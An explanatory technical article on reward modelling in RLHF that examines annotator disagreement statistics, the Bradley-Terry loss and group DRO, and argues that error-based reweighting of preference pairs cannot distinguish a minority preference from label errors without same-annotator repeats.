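# How error-based reweighting mistakes annotator disagreement for minority groups in preference data

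## Preference pairs, reward models and worst-group training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI language model on people's judgements of its answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then ask people to compare answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly on the reward model. Errors in the reward model therefore carry over into the language model.

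Annotators often disagree about which answer is better, and a reward model that does well on average may predict a smaller group's judgements poorly. Error-based reweighting is one proposed remedy. A developer trains a first model, collects the training examples it gets wrong (the error set), and gives them more weight in a second round of training, in the hope that they come from groups whose judgements the first model predicted poorly. But a model can also get an example wrong because the annotator made a mistake or had no real preference, and reweighting gives those examples more weight too.

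### Collecting a preference pair

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that records which response an annotator preferred. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes an early interface from the AI company Anthropic in which the annotator chats with a model and has to choose between two responses. Many interfaces also ask how strongly the annotator prefers one response. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so the annotator had to favor one response. For training, the developers then kept only which response the annotator preferred.

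That reduction gives strong and weak preferences the same label. A pair is a near-tie when the annotator has little or no preference but must choose, and the label doesn't record that. Lambert gives an example from his own use of ChatGPT, which once asked him to pick between two responses with very similar content. The label is also only relative, so one response enters the dataset as the preferred one even if both are wrong.

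### The Bradley-Terry loss

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on the end, which converts the model's final internal state into a single number. That number is the score, r, of a response to a prompt. To train it, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, and list sports rankings among its uses. In the model, every competitor has a strength, and the chance that one beats another is its share of their combined strength. If each strength is e to the power of a score r, the chance that response A beats response B becomes

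σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores counts, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label the annotator actually chose:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

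Training lowers this loss by changing the model's parameters in small steps, and the gradient determines how much each pair contributes to the change. For a pair with score gap d = r_chosen − r_rejected, *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient as (σ(d) − 1) multiplied by the gradient of d. The gradient of d is the direction in which the parameters would move to widen the gap. The other factor has size 1 − σ(d), the probability the model currently gives to the opposite label, and it scales the pair's contribution.

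| Score gap d | Probability given to the label | Loss | Pull, 1 − σ(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |

A misranked pair is one for which the reward model scores the rejected response above the preferred one, so its gap d is negative. The factor 1 − σ(d), which sets how strongly a pair affects training, is more than seven times as large at a gap of −2 as at +2. Ordinary training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model gets wrong, even without reweighting. Because the factor depends only on the gap, it is the same for an annotator's misclick as for another annotator's unusual but firm view if the model is equally wrong about both labels.

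The gradient of d also varies from pair to pair, and Xie and colleagues show that it grows with the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. Two pieces of code that differ by one fatal bug have very similar representations, so the pair gets a weak update even when the model misranks it. A refusal and a harmful answer have very different representations, so that pair gets a strong update. Misranked pairs therefore get the largest updates among pairs whose responses are about equally far apart, but not necessarily across all pairs.

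### What the model learns from split labels

Suppose that on one kind of pair a share p of the labels favours response A and the rest favour response B. Let g be the score gap r_A − r_B. The average loss is then

−p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g).

Its derivative with respect to g works out as σ(g) − p, which is zero when σ(g) = p. Solving for g gives

g = log(p / (1 − p)),

a result that Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describe as standard.

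If 80 of 100 labels are for A and 20 are for B, the fitted reward gap is log 4, or about 1.39, in favour of A. Each majority label then has a loss of 0.22 and a gradient of magnitude 0.2, while each minority label has a loss of 1.61 and a gradient of magnitude 0.8. The total gradients on the two sides balance at 16 each, so the gap is already optimal and more training on the same labels will not change it. All 20 pairs labelled B are still misranked, each with about seven times the loss of a pair labelled A. A method that selects high-loss pairs will therefore select these 20 however good the model is.

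The same arithmetic applies whatever produced the split. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the distribution of labels and make no assumption about the process behind it. They prove that Bradley-Terry training recovers the share of labels favouring each response, as long as a single scoring function can reproduce all those shares. If none can, training finds the closest fit. For example, no assignment of scores fits cyclic preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

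Many real datasets contain just one label per pair, so p for an individual pair is either 0 or 1, and the formula would give an infinite gap. The formula instead describes sets of pairs similar enough that the model scores them alike. A large model that passes over the data many times can start to memorise individual labels, and the balance above then no longer holds. Lambert notes that reward models are usually trained for a single pass to avoid overfitting.

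When the gap between two responses' scores is near zero, calling the pair "misranked" means less. Mohri and Zhong consider responses so similar that no model in the class can score them far apart. The loss on such a pair stays close to log 2, about 0.69, whichever response scores higher, so a model can have almost the lowest possible loss and still rank the two in the wrong order.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

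Average accuracy is the share of all test examples a model gets right. Worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group it handles worst. The two can differ widely, and the standard demonstrations come from classification. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly over water and landbirds mostly over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary model reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group, because it used the background as a shortcut, which usually gives the right answer but fails for birds on the less common background.

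When the training data record which group each example belongs to, there is a direct remedy. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group in place of the average loss:

minimise over models: the maximum over groups g of (average loss on group g).

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each training step, it multiplies each weight by a factor that grows exponentially with that group's current loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and takes the next step on the weighted losses.

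Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO does little by itself for a large neural network, because the network can fit every training example, leaving no loss to reduce in any group. On CelebA, where the task is to tell blond hair from dark in photos of celebrities and blond men are rare, group DRO under standard settings scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as ordinary training. Worst-group accuracy improved once the researchers kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large parameters or by stopping training early. In MultiNLI, the third dataset in their comparison, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the shortcut is that negation words usually signal a contradiction.

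| Dataset | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO, stopped early: average | Group DRO, stopped early: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Early stopping alone does not explain the improvement. An ordinary model stopped early got 6.7% on the worst Waterbirds group.

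Group DRO carries over to preference pairs if the preference loss replaces the classification loss. *FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such version, Group Robust Preference Optimization by Ramesh and colleagues, which trains a language model directly on the pairs and gives more weight to groups with high loss. Because the weights apply to whole groups, one stray label hardly changes them. But noise can still affect group DRO. By the arithmetic above, a group whose labels split 80 to 20 has an average loss of at least 0.50, while a group that splits 95 to 5 can reach 0.20. The first group may therefore keep getting extra weight after the model has nothing left to learn about it.

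All of this requires group labels, which preference datasets usually lack. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's public arena for comparing chatbots, which collects no socio-demographic information because its designers wanted to protect privacy and let people use it without an account. As a result, nobody can analyse preferences by user group or correct for underrepresented groups. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that annotation researchers more widely often publish one aggregated label per item or omit the annotators' characteristics. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes an exception, the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 people in five countries made a median of 67 comparisons each and were told to give their own opinion, with no outside rubric. Without records of that kind, developers turn to methods that infer the neglected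 group from the model's errors.

### Two meanings of "minority group"

The minority in Waterbirds is a set of images. In preference data, "minority" can mean a set of pairs or a set of people, and reweighting can achieve very different things in the two cases.

In a shortcut-conflicting pair, a feature that usually predicts the label predicts the wrong one. Length is the best-known example. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Annotators had preferred the longer response in 58% of the test pairs. A reward model built on Gemma2-9B ranked 80.9% of those pairs correctly, but only 47.6% of the pairs where annotators had preferred the shorter response, slightly worse than chance.

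These two sets of pairs don't contradict each other. If the correct answer wins in both, short in one and long in the other, a score that tracks correctness gets both right. Zhao and colleagues moved partway towards such a score by training a small model to predict the reward from length alone, then penalising the reward model for agreeing with it. Accuracy rose to 66.4% on the pairs where the shorter response had won and fell to 69.1% on the rest, while overall accuracy rose from 66.4% to 67.3%. On a second base model, Qwen2.5-7B, the gap narrowed in the same way, but overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Groups like these are also easy to label once someone has thought of the shortcut, because it only requires counting words.

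A minority preference is one that a smaller share of people hold and would express again if asked. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, constructed an example from movie reviews. The majority wants text with positive sentiment and is indifferent to length, while the minority wants concise text and is indifferent to sentiment. The two groups can accept the same label on many pairs, such as one that favors a short, cheerful review over a long, gloomy one. But they want opposite labels when a long, cheerful review is paired with a short, gloomy one. The language model trained with a single reward wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far such a model falls short of the best model for a given group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks.

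Giving the minority's labels more weight does not resolve this conflict. Suppose 80 people choose a long, cheerful review and 20 choose a short, gloomy one. If each minority label counts four times, the two sides weigh the same and the model fits equal rewards to both reviews. If each counts five times, the short review wins and the model misranks the pair for the 80. Group DRO, even with every annotator's group correctly identified, would stop at equal rewards, where both groups have a loss of 0.69. On shortcut-conflicting pairs, the same procedure can reduce both groups' losses together.

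Satisfying both groups requires more than one score. Chakraborty and colleagues fit several reward models, one for each inferred group, then train the language model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, learn a collection of reward functions in which the share that score one response above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. The method doesn't require annotator identities, but it does require knowing how annotators split.

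When an annotator picks the shorter response, the pair conflicts with the length shortcut whatever the reason for the choice. The shorter response may have been better, in which case a good reward model should learn to rank it first for everyone, or the annotator may like brevity where most people like detail. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether people's preferences are independent of length, and observe that people often favour more detailed answers.

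## How often annotators disagree and why

Two annotators who compare the same two responses typically agree about 60% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Another annotator would therefore have reversed many of the labels used to train a reward model. The disagreement rate depends on how a study measures it, and the rate alone does not explain why people disagreed.

### Agreement rates since 2019

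OpenAI published some of the first figures on annotator agreement in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), for which people chose the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's labelers compared two summaries at a time and agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons. The researchers agreed with each other on 73%, ranging from about 65% when both summaries came from the same model to about 80% when one came from a model and the other from a person.

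In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which covers a wider range of requests, the labelers who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic's figure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) is lower, about 63%, but it measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Anthropic did not filter those workers by agreement and judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were.

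Later studies often collect several labels for every pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed the individual labels behind two public datasets. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, annotators chose a response or declared a tie, and marked each preference as significant or slight. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

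*Diverging Preferences* counts a pair as diverging if its annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. HelpSteer2 had a smaller share of diverging pairs, but a larger share in which each response was significantly preferred by at least one annotator (15%, compared with 11% in MultiPref).

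For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 experts to judge 5,651 pairs of long research reports. For *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected labels on 1,752 pairs from 11 kinds of task. *SocialArena* (2026) tests the social intelligence of language models.

| Study | Annotators per pair | What they could choose | Result |
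|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | 4 | Either response (significantly or slightly better) or a tie | 39% of pairs diverging; weighted kappa 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | A score from 1 to 5 for each response | 24% of pairs diverging; weighted kappa 0.389 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 4 | Either response or a tie | 67.0% agreement between one annotator and the majority of the other three |
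| Lv and colleagues | 3 | Either response | 71.4% agreement between two annotators; 57.8% of pairs unanimous; Fleiss' kappa 0.428 |
| *SocialArena* | 3 | One of four labels | 39.2% of samples unanimous |

### Why the rates are hard to compare

The share of pairs with disagreement rises with the number of annotators per pair. In Lv and colleagues' data, two experts disagree on 28.6% of pairs, and 42.2% of pairs have at least one dissenter among their three experts. A fourth expert would raise that to about 53% if each expert departed from the usual choice independently and at the same rate. MultiPref's 39% comes from four annotators per pair and leaves out the mildest conflicts, so it does not imply more disagreement than Lv and colleagues' 28.6%.

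Allowing ties also changes how often annotators disagree. Lyu and colleagues' annotators declared a tie in 4.9% of judgements. In *ReFigBench* (2026), where people compared reconstructions of scientific figures, about 30% of judgements expressed no decisive preference, and annotators agreed on only 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one of them judged. Lv and colleagues did not allow ties, because in pilot studies ties were concentrated on borderline pairs and made those the noisiest part of the data. But annotators who are forced to choose may still be indifferent, and two indifferent annotators will disagree about half the time.

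How a question is asked affects how often annotators agree, even on the same pairs. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators judged the visual appeal of images by comparing them directly and by scoring them separately. At least four of the five agreed on 65.6% of 612 pairs when they compared the images directly, but on 52.7% when the researchers derived preferences from the scores, as Zhang and colleagues did for HelpSteer2.

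Raw agreement also depends on how many options annotators have. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Lv and colleagues' annotators agreed 71.4% of the time. With two options, chance agreement is about 50%, so their kappa is (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.428. The patterns in *SocialArena* imply that two annotators agree only 56.7% of the time, but kappa is almost the same, at 0.42, because chance agreement is 25% with four equally common labels. If annotators used some labels more than others, chance agreement would be higher and kappa lower.

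Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend kappa and related measures over raw percentages for similar reasons. Even kappas are not always comparable. Zhang and colleagues' kappa of 0.268 and Lv and colleagues' 0.428 measure different things, because Zhang and colleagues used a weighted version that penalises a conflict between two significant preferences more than one between two slight preferences.

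Finally, the disagreement rate depends on which pairs researchers include. Lv and colleagues removed weak reports and kept the two best for each question, which makes the comparisons harder. The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the samples with high disagreement, so it shows less disagreement than the full data. Zhang and colleagues had to put those samples back.

### Four sources of disagreement

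Kraus and Kroll divide annotator disagreement into noise and signal, and say that subjective tasks contain both. Noise comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, while signal arises when a task requires annotators to draw on their own beliefs and experience. For preference pairs, it helps to distinguish four sources of disagreement because each calls for a different remedy. The example pairs below come from Zhang and colleagues, though deciding which source explains a real annotator's label requires interpretation.

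Label error is one cause of disagreement. In one example, a prompt asks for an algorithm that finds a generator of a multiplicative group, and a response proposes the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. An annotator who misses the mistake may prefer that response, but would probably withdraw the choice after rechecking it carefully.

Annotators can disagree when two responses are nearly tied. For example, a user asks for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Both responses use the style, one with a "mumbling pot" and the other with a "kitchen-bramble". An annotator who likes them equally still has to pick one, and might pick the other on another day.

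Annotators can disagree because the task is ambiguous. In one example, a user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response the model describes itself as robust and scalable, while in the other it prints the command prompt a user of the database would see. Annotators will choose differently depending on how they interpret the request, and a clearer request could resolve the disagreement.

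Annotators sometimes disagree because a minority of them have a different preference. Two models were asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One wrote 356 words and the other wrote 53. Suppose most annotators want the detail, but a few prefer short answers to such questions and would choose the short one again.

The annotators' instructions can also be ambiguous. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety in separate questions and agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When a single question asked for an overall preference, leaving annotators to decide how to weigh the two qualities, agreement fell to 61.65%.

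Annotators may disagree about a pair for more than one reason. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) discusses the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, while Malaysia, including Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. Someone from Sabah might firmly prefer the later date, but it is also unclear which country the question refers to.

Chua and colleagues had three Malaysian participants judge each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. For 79% of 107 prompts, at least two responses won majority support, which they present as evidence that several answers can be valid at once. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce two or more majority-supported responses for about 80% of prompts. The participants' written reasons, some of which describe coherent local or cultural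 viewpoints, are therefore better evidence for multiple valid answers than the 79% figure.

It remains uncertain how common each source of disagreement is, but agreement varies with the task. Lv and colleagues found a kappa of 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts. In Lyu and colleagues' data, agreement was 74.3% for reasoning over numerical data and 59.5% for open questions. Differences in taste or a larger number of near-ties would produce this pattern, but uniform lapses of attention would not.

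Other evidence suggests that many choices are not firm. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on summaries they had discussed with each other, so some of their earlier disagreement probably came from missed details or unsettled criteria, although they may also have persuaded each other. Individuals also change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants preferred the same response again after three days in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

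### The reasons Zhang and colleagues inferred

Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown of why annotators disagree. They read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. The categories' shares add up to more than 100% because one pair can have several causes.

| Category | What differs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The responses follow different valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
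| Verbosity | Amount of detail, explanation or examples | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Use of lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Technical depth and assumed expertise | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to hold back on grounds of harm | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to decline a task as beyond the model | 4% | 4% |
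| Comply vs. refuse | One response answers and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse vs. refuse | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from annotators' individual preferences, not from error. They report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements. Their conclusion seriously challenges the common practice of treating every dissenting label as noise, but their evidence is indirect.

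The researchers inferred the reasons from the pairs and did not ask the annotators. Three of them separately categorised another 50 pairs from each dataset, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58, so they often disagreed about the reasons. Responses often differ in length even when annotators agree, and the researchers examined only diverging pairs, so the 38% and 44% for verbosity do not show whether length differences are more common when annotators disagree.

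The taxonomy also has no category for careless labels. Its "errors" are errors in the responses, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently. If an annotator clicked the wrong button on the necklace pair, a reader would see one long answer, one short answer and a split vote, and would reasonably attribute the disagreement to verbosity. The shares therefore describe what people could have disagreed about, but they don't show how many dissenting annotators would make the same choice again.

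### From a disagreement rate to an error rate

A simple model converts disagreement into an error rate. Suppose each pair has one correct label and each annotator gets it wrong independently with probability e. Two annotators disagree when exactly one of them errs. That can happen in two ways, each with probability e(1 − e), so the disagreement rate d is

d = 2e(1 − e), which gives e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

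Disagreement on 25% of pairs implies that each annotator errs on about 15% of them, and disagreement on 33% implies about 21%. The error rate is more than half the disagreement rate because two annotators who both err on a pair agree.

Now suppose that nobody errs, but a share m of annotators holds the opposite preference. Two annotators drawn at random disagree with probability 2m(1 − m), the same formula with a different letter. A stable minority of 15% to 21% would therefore produce the same 25% to 33% disagreement. Near-ties would too. If annotators toss a coin on a share t of pairs and always agree on the rest, they disagree on t/2 of all pairs. Lv and colleagues' figure of 28.6% fits all of these cases:

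| Assumed source of disagreement | What a rate of 28.6% implies |
|---|---|
| Independent label errors only | Each annotator errs on about 17% of pairs |
| A stable minority only | About 17% of annotators hold the opposite preference |
| Errors and a minority of equal size | About 10% of each |
| Near-ties only | Annotators toss a coin on about 57% of pairs |

The difference matters when researchers judge a reward model. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound on accuracy for any model trained on their labels, and attribute most of their own model's remaining error to ambiguous samples. Their test labels are majority votes of three experts. If all the disagreement came from coin tosses, even a perfect model would match about 71% of those votes, consistent with their bound. If it came from each expert independently making errors 17% of the time, voting would correct many of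 the errors, and a perfect model could match about 92%.

In the OpenAI summary data, replacing one labeler's choice with the majority choice of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% on comparisons with enough labels. If all disagreement had come from near-ties, on which people choose at random, agreement would have stayed at 72%, because the majority of three random choices is still random. Independent errors would have raised it to about 78%. Near-ties were therefore probably not the only source of disagreement. But a stable minority among both labelers and researchers would have produced the same rise as errors, because the vote would usually follow the majority's preference.

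The formula can also underestimate errors. If annotators err more on some pairs than on others, the disagreement rate is lower than the formula predicts by twice the variance of e across pairs, so a given rate implies a higher average error. The disagreement rate also doesn't count mistakes that every annotator makes, such as when a confidently stated falsehood fools them all.

### "Noise rates" estimated from a model's errors

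Some published noise rates do not come from comparing annotators. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels that contradict a classifier's predictions. Their estimated noise ratio is the number of flagged samples divided by the total.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged |
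|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP (Reddit) | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

A flag means that the label differs from the classifier's prediction. The annotator may have made a mistake or held a minority preference, or the classifier may have lacked the information to predict the label.

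Missing information is a likely reason for the two highest figures. Pan and colleagues study models that learn from one response at a time, each with its own label. That suits HelpSteer, where annotators scored each response for helpfulness, and Pan and colleagues label each response by whether its score is above the median. But HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses people preferred. A classifier that sees only one of the two has to guess whether it was preferred, so a good response that lost to a better one would look like an error.

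The 39% is also hard to interpret as a rate of random errors in HH-RLHF's preference labels. If 39% of the labels were random errors, even a perfect model would match only 61% of held-out labels. The ordinary reward models that Zhao and colleagues trained on Anthropic's data for their work on length bias matched 66% to 67%.

HH-RLHF may still be noisier than other datasets. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) deliberately reversed some labels in four datasets. They found that models trained on HH-RLHF lost confidence faster than most, and took this as a possible sign that its original labels were noisier. They also found that its paired responses are much more alike than UltraFeedback's, which can make them hard to rank even when every label is right.

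A low figure does not prove that annotators agree. HelpSteer's figure is 3.58%, while 24% of pairs diverge in its successor, HelpSteer2, although the two numbers come from different data and measure different things. A well-calibrated classifier gives both labels about the same probability when annotators split evenly, so there are no strong grounds to flag either one. If annotators split 80 to 20, the classifier is more likely to flag the minority's labels, which also have high loss.

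In practice, reward models are not that well calibrated. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small score gaps identify the pairs on which annotators strongly disagree, using a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, so their score gaps did not usefully indicate whether annotators disagreed.

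Pan and colleagues use the Cleanlab estimate to decide how much training data their method leaves out. If some of the labels it leaves out express a minority preference, the reward model learns less about that minority. Error-based reweighting would instead give many of the same labels extra weight.

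## Why one label per pair cannot tell a minority view from an error

Two hypothetical populations of annotators compare the same two responses, A and B. In the divided population, 82% of people always prefer A and 18% always prefer B. In the careless population, everyone prefers A, but each person picks B by mistake 18% of the time. A developer collects one label from each of 1,000 people in one of these populations and keeps no record of who gave which. Either way, about 820 labels are for A and 180 are for B, so the developer cannot tell from the labels which population produced them.

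A reward model learns the same score gap from both populations, log(0.82 / 0.18), or about 1.52 in favour of A. Error-based reweighting also selects the same 180 labels for B in both. In the divided population, these labels record a minority preference. In the careless population, they are all errors, and giving them more total weight than the other 820 labels would make the model rank B above A even though nobody prefers B.

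In practice, the 1,000 labels would usually come from 1,000 similar pairs with one label each. Collecting many labels for each pair would show how people split on it, but the developer in the thought experiment already has that information, and it doesn't help.

### Three quantities behind a label

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly which explanations of a disagreement fit a given set of labels. In their model, every annotator has a stable type, which includes both lasting values and habits, such as how the person interprets the task. For each pair, an annotator may prefer A, prefer B or have no strict preference, for example because the two seem tied or impossible to compare. If the interface forces a choice, an annotator with no strict preference picks A or B at random with equal probability.

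Let m be the probability that a given annotator prefers A minus the probability that the same annotator prefers B. Someone who always prefers A has m = 1, and someone who always prefers B has m = −1. A careless annotator who slips 18% of the time has m = 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. Let a be the probability that the annotator has no strict preference. Three quantities then describe the population:

- average preference, μ = the average of m across annotators
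- persistent disagreement, τ = the variance of m across annotators
- non-binary mass, α = the average of a across annotators

The share of labels favouring A is (1 + μ) / 2. Both populations have μ = 0.64, so 82% of their labels favour A. In the careless population, everyone has the same m, so τ = 0. In the divided population, m is either 1 or −1, so m² is always 1 and τ = 1 − 0.64² = 0.59.

Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices determine μ and nothing else. For a given μ, the labels are compatible with every combination of α and τ in the region

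0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Both limits follow from |m| ≤ 1 − a, which holds because an annotator who has no strict preference a fraction a of the time can lean towards either response by at most 1 − a. Averaging over annotators gives the limit on α. Because |m| ≤ 1, m² ≤ |m|, so the average of m² is at most 1 − α. That average equals μ² + τ, which gives the limit on τ. To prove that populations exist throughout the region, the researchers construct one in which everyone is identical (τ = 0) and one in which each person always picks A, always picks B or is always indifferent (τ at its maximum). Mixing the two produces every value of τ in between.

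With μ = 0.64, α can be anything up to 0.36, and τ anything up to 0.59 − α. The region is largest when the labels split evenly. Saravanan and colleagues describe three populations that all produce a 50/50 split, and each calls for a different response from the developer:

| Population | τ | α | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's preference varies at random between A and B | 0 | 0 | Denoise: treat the variation as noise |
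| Half the people always prefer A, half always prefer B | 1 | 0 | Personalise: serve the two groups differently |
| Nobody has a strict preference | 0 | 1 | Ask for more information, or abstain |

It is optimistic to assume that indifferent annotators choose by a fair coin flip. If they tend to pick the response on the left, the labels mix that habit with people's preferences, and the developer cannot recover even μ.

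### Why more anonymous labels do not help

Suppose a test uses the labels to classify a population as either divided or careless. Because both populations produce labels with the same probabilities, the test returns "divided" equally often for both. If it does so 30% of the time, it is wrong about the careless population 30% of the time and about the divided population 70% of the time. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Saravanan and colleagues prove this for any test and any number of labels. They also extend the result to decisions. If denoising is right for one population and personalising is right for the other, any rule based on these labels will lead to the wrong choice at least half the time for one of them.

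The result applies to anything a developer can compute from anonymous labels, including a reward model's loss on them. Developers can still use information from outside the labels to make an informed guess. For example, a company that knows its annotators were rushing has good reason to suspect errors.

The proof also extends to datasets with many pairs, because the model does not restrict how a person's preference on one pair relates to their preference on another. The results below on mixtures of Bradley-Terry models depend on adding such a restriction.

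### Asking the same person twice

A same-annotator repeat, in which one person labels the same pair twice, distinguishes the divided population from the careless one. To see why, count a label for A as +1 and a label for B as −1. The product of two labels is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so the probability that they differ is

(1 − average product) / 2.

Labels from two different annotators are independent and each averages μ, so their product averages μ². Disagreement between different annotators is therefore

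D_diff = (1 − μ²) / 2.

Now take two labels from the same annotator. If that person decides afresh each time, the product averages m². Across all annotators, m² averages μ² + τ, because a variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Disagreement between an annotator's own two labels is therefore

D_same = (1 − μ² − τ) / 2,

and subtracting one from the other leaves

D_diff − D_same = τ / 2.

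In both populations, two annotators disagree 29.5% of the time, close to the 28.6% that Lv and colleagues found among their experts. Annotators in the divided population never contradict themselves, so D_same = 0 and τ = 2 × 0.295 = 0.59. In the careless population, an annotator's own two labels differ as often as two people's labels do, so D_same = 0.295 and τ = 0.

A few repeats are enough to separate such extreme cases. If 20 careless annotators each judged the pair twice, about six would contradict themselves, and the chance that none would is less than one in a thousand. Measuring τ precisely is much harder. To guarantee an estimate within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the general error bound proved by Saravanan and colleagues would require about 3,500 repeats and 14,000 single labels on one pair. The bound is conservative, but it suggests that researchers will usually have to average over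 many pairs. The identity still holds for those averages if both disagreement rates come from the same mix of pairs.

### What persistent disagreement can and cannot establish

A value of τ above zero means that annotators differ in some lasting way. It doesn't mean that some of them prefer B. All five populations below produce 82% of labels for A, but only the divided population contains a minority preference for B:

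| Population | τ | α | D_diff | D_same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided: 18% always prefer B | 0.59 | 0 | 29.5% | 0% |
| Careless: everyone prefers A and slips 18% of the time | 0 | 0 | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| Everyone prefers A; half never slip, half slip 36% of the time | 0.13 | 0 | 29.5% | 23.0% |
| 64% always prefer A, 36% are always indifferent | 0.23 | 0.36 | 29.5% | 18.0% |
| Everyone is indifferent 36% of the time and otherwise prefers A | 0 | 0.36 | 29.5% | 29.5% |

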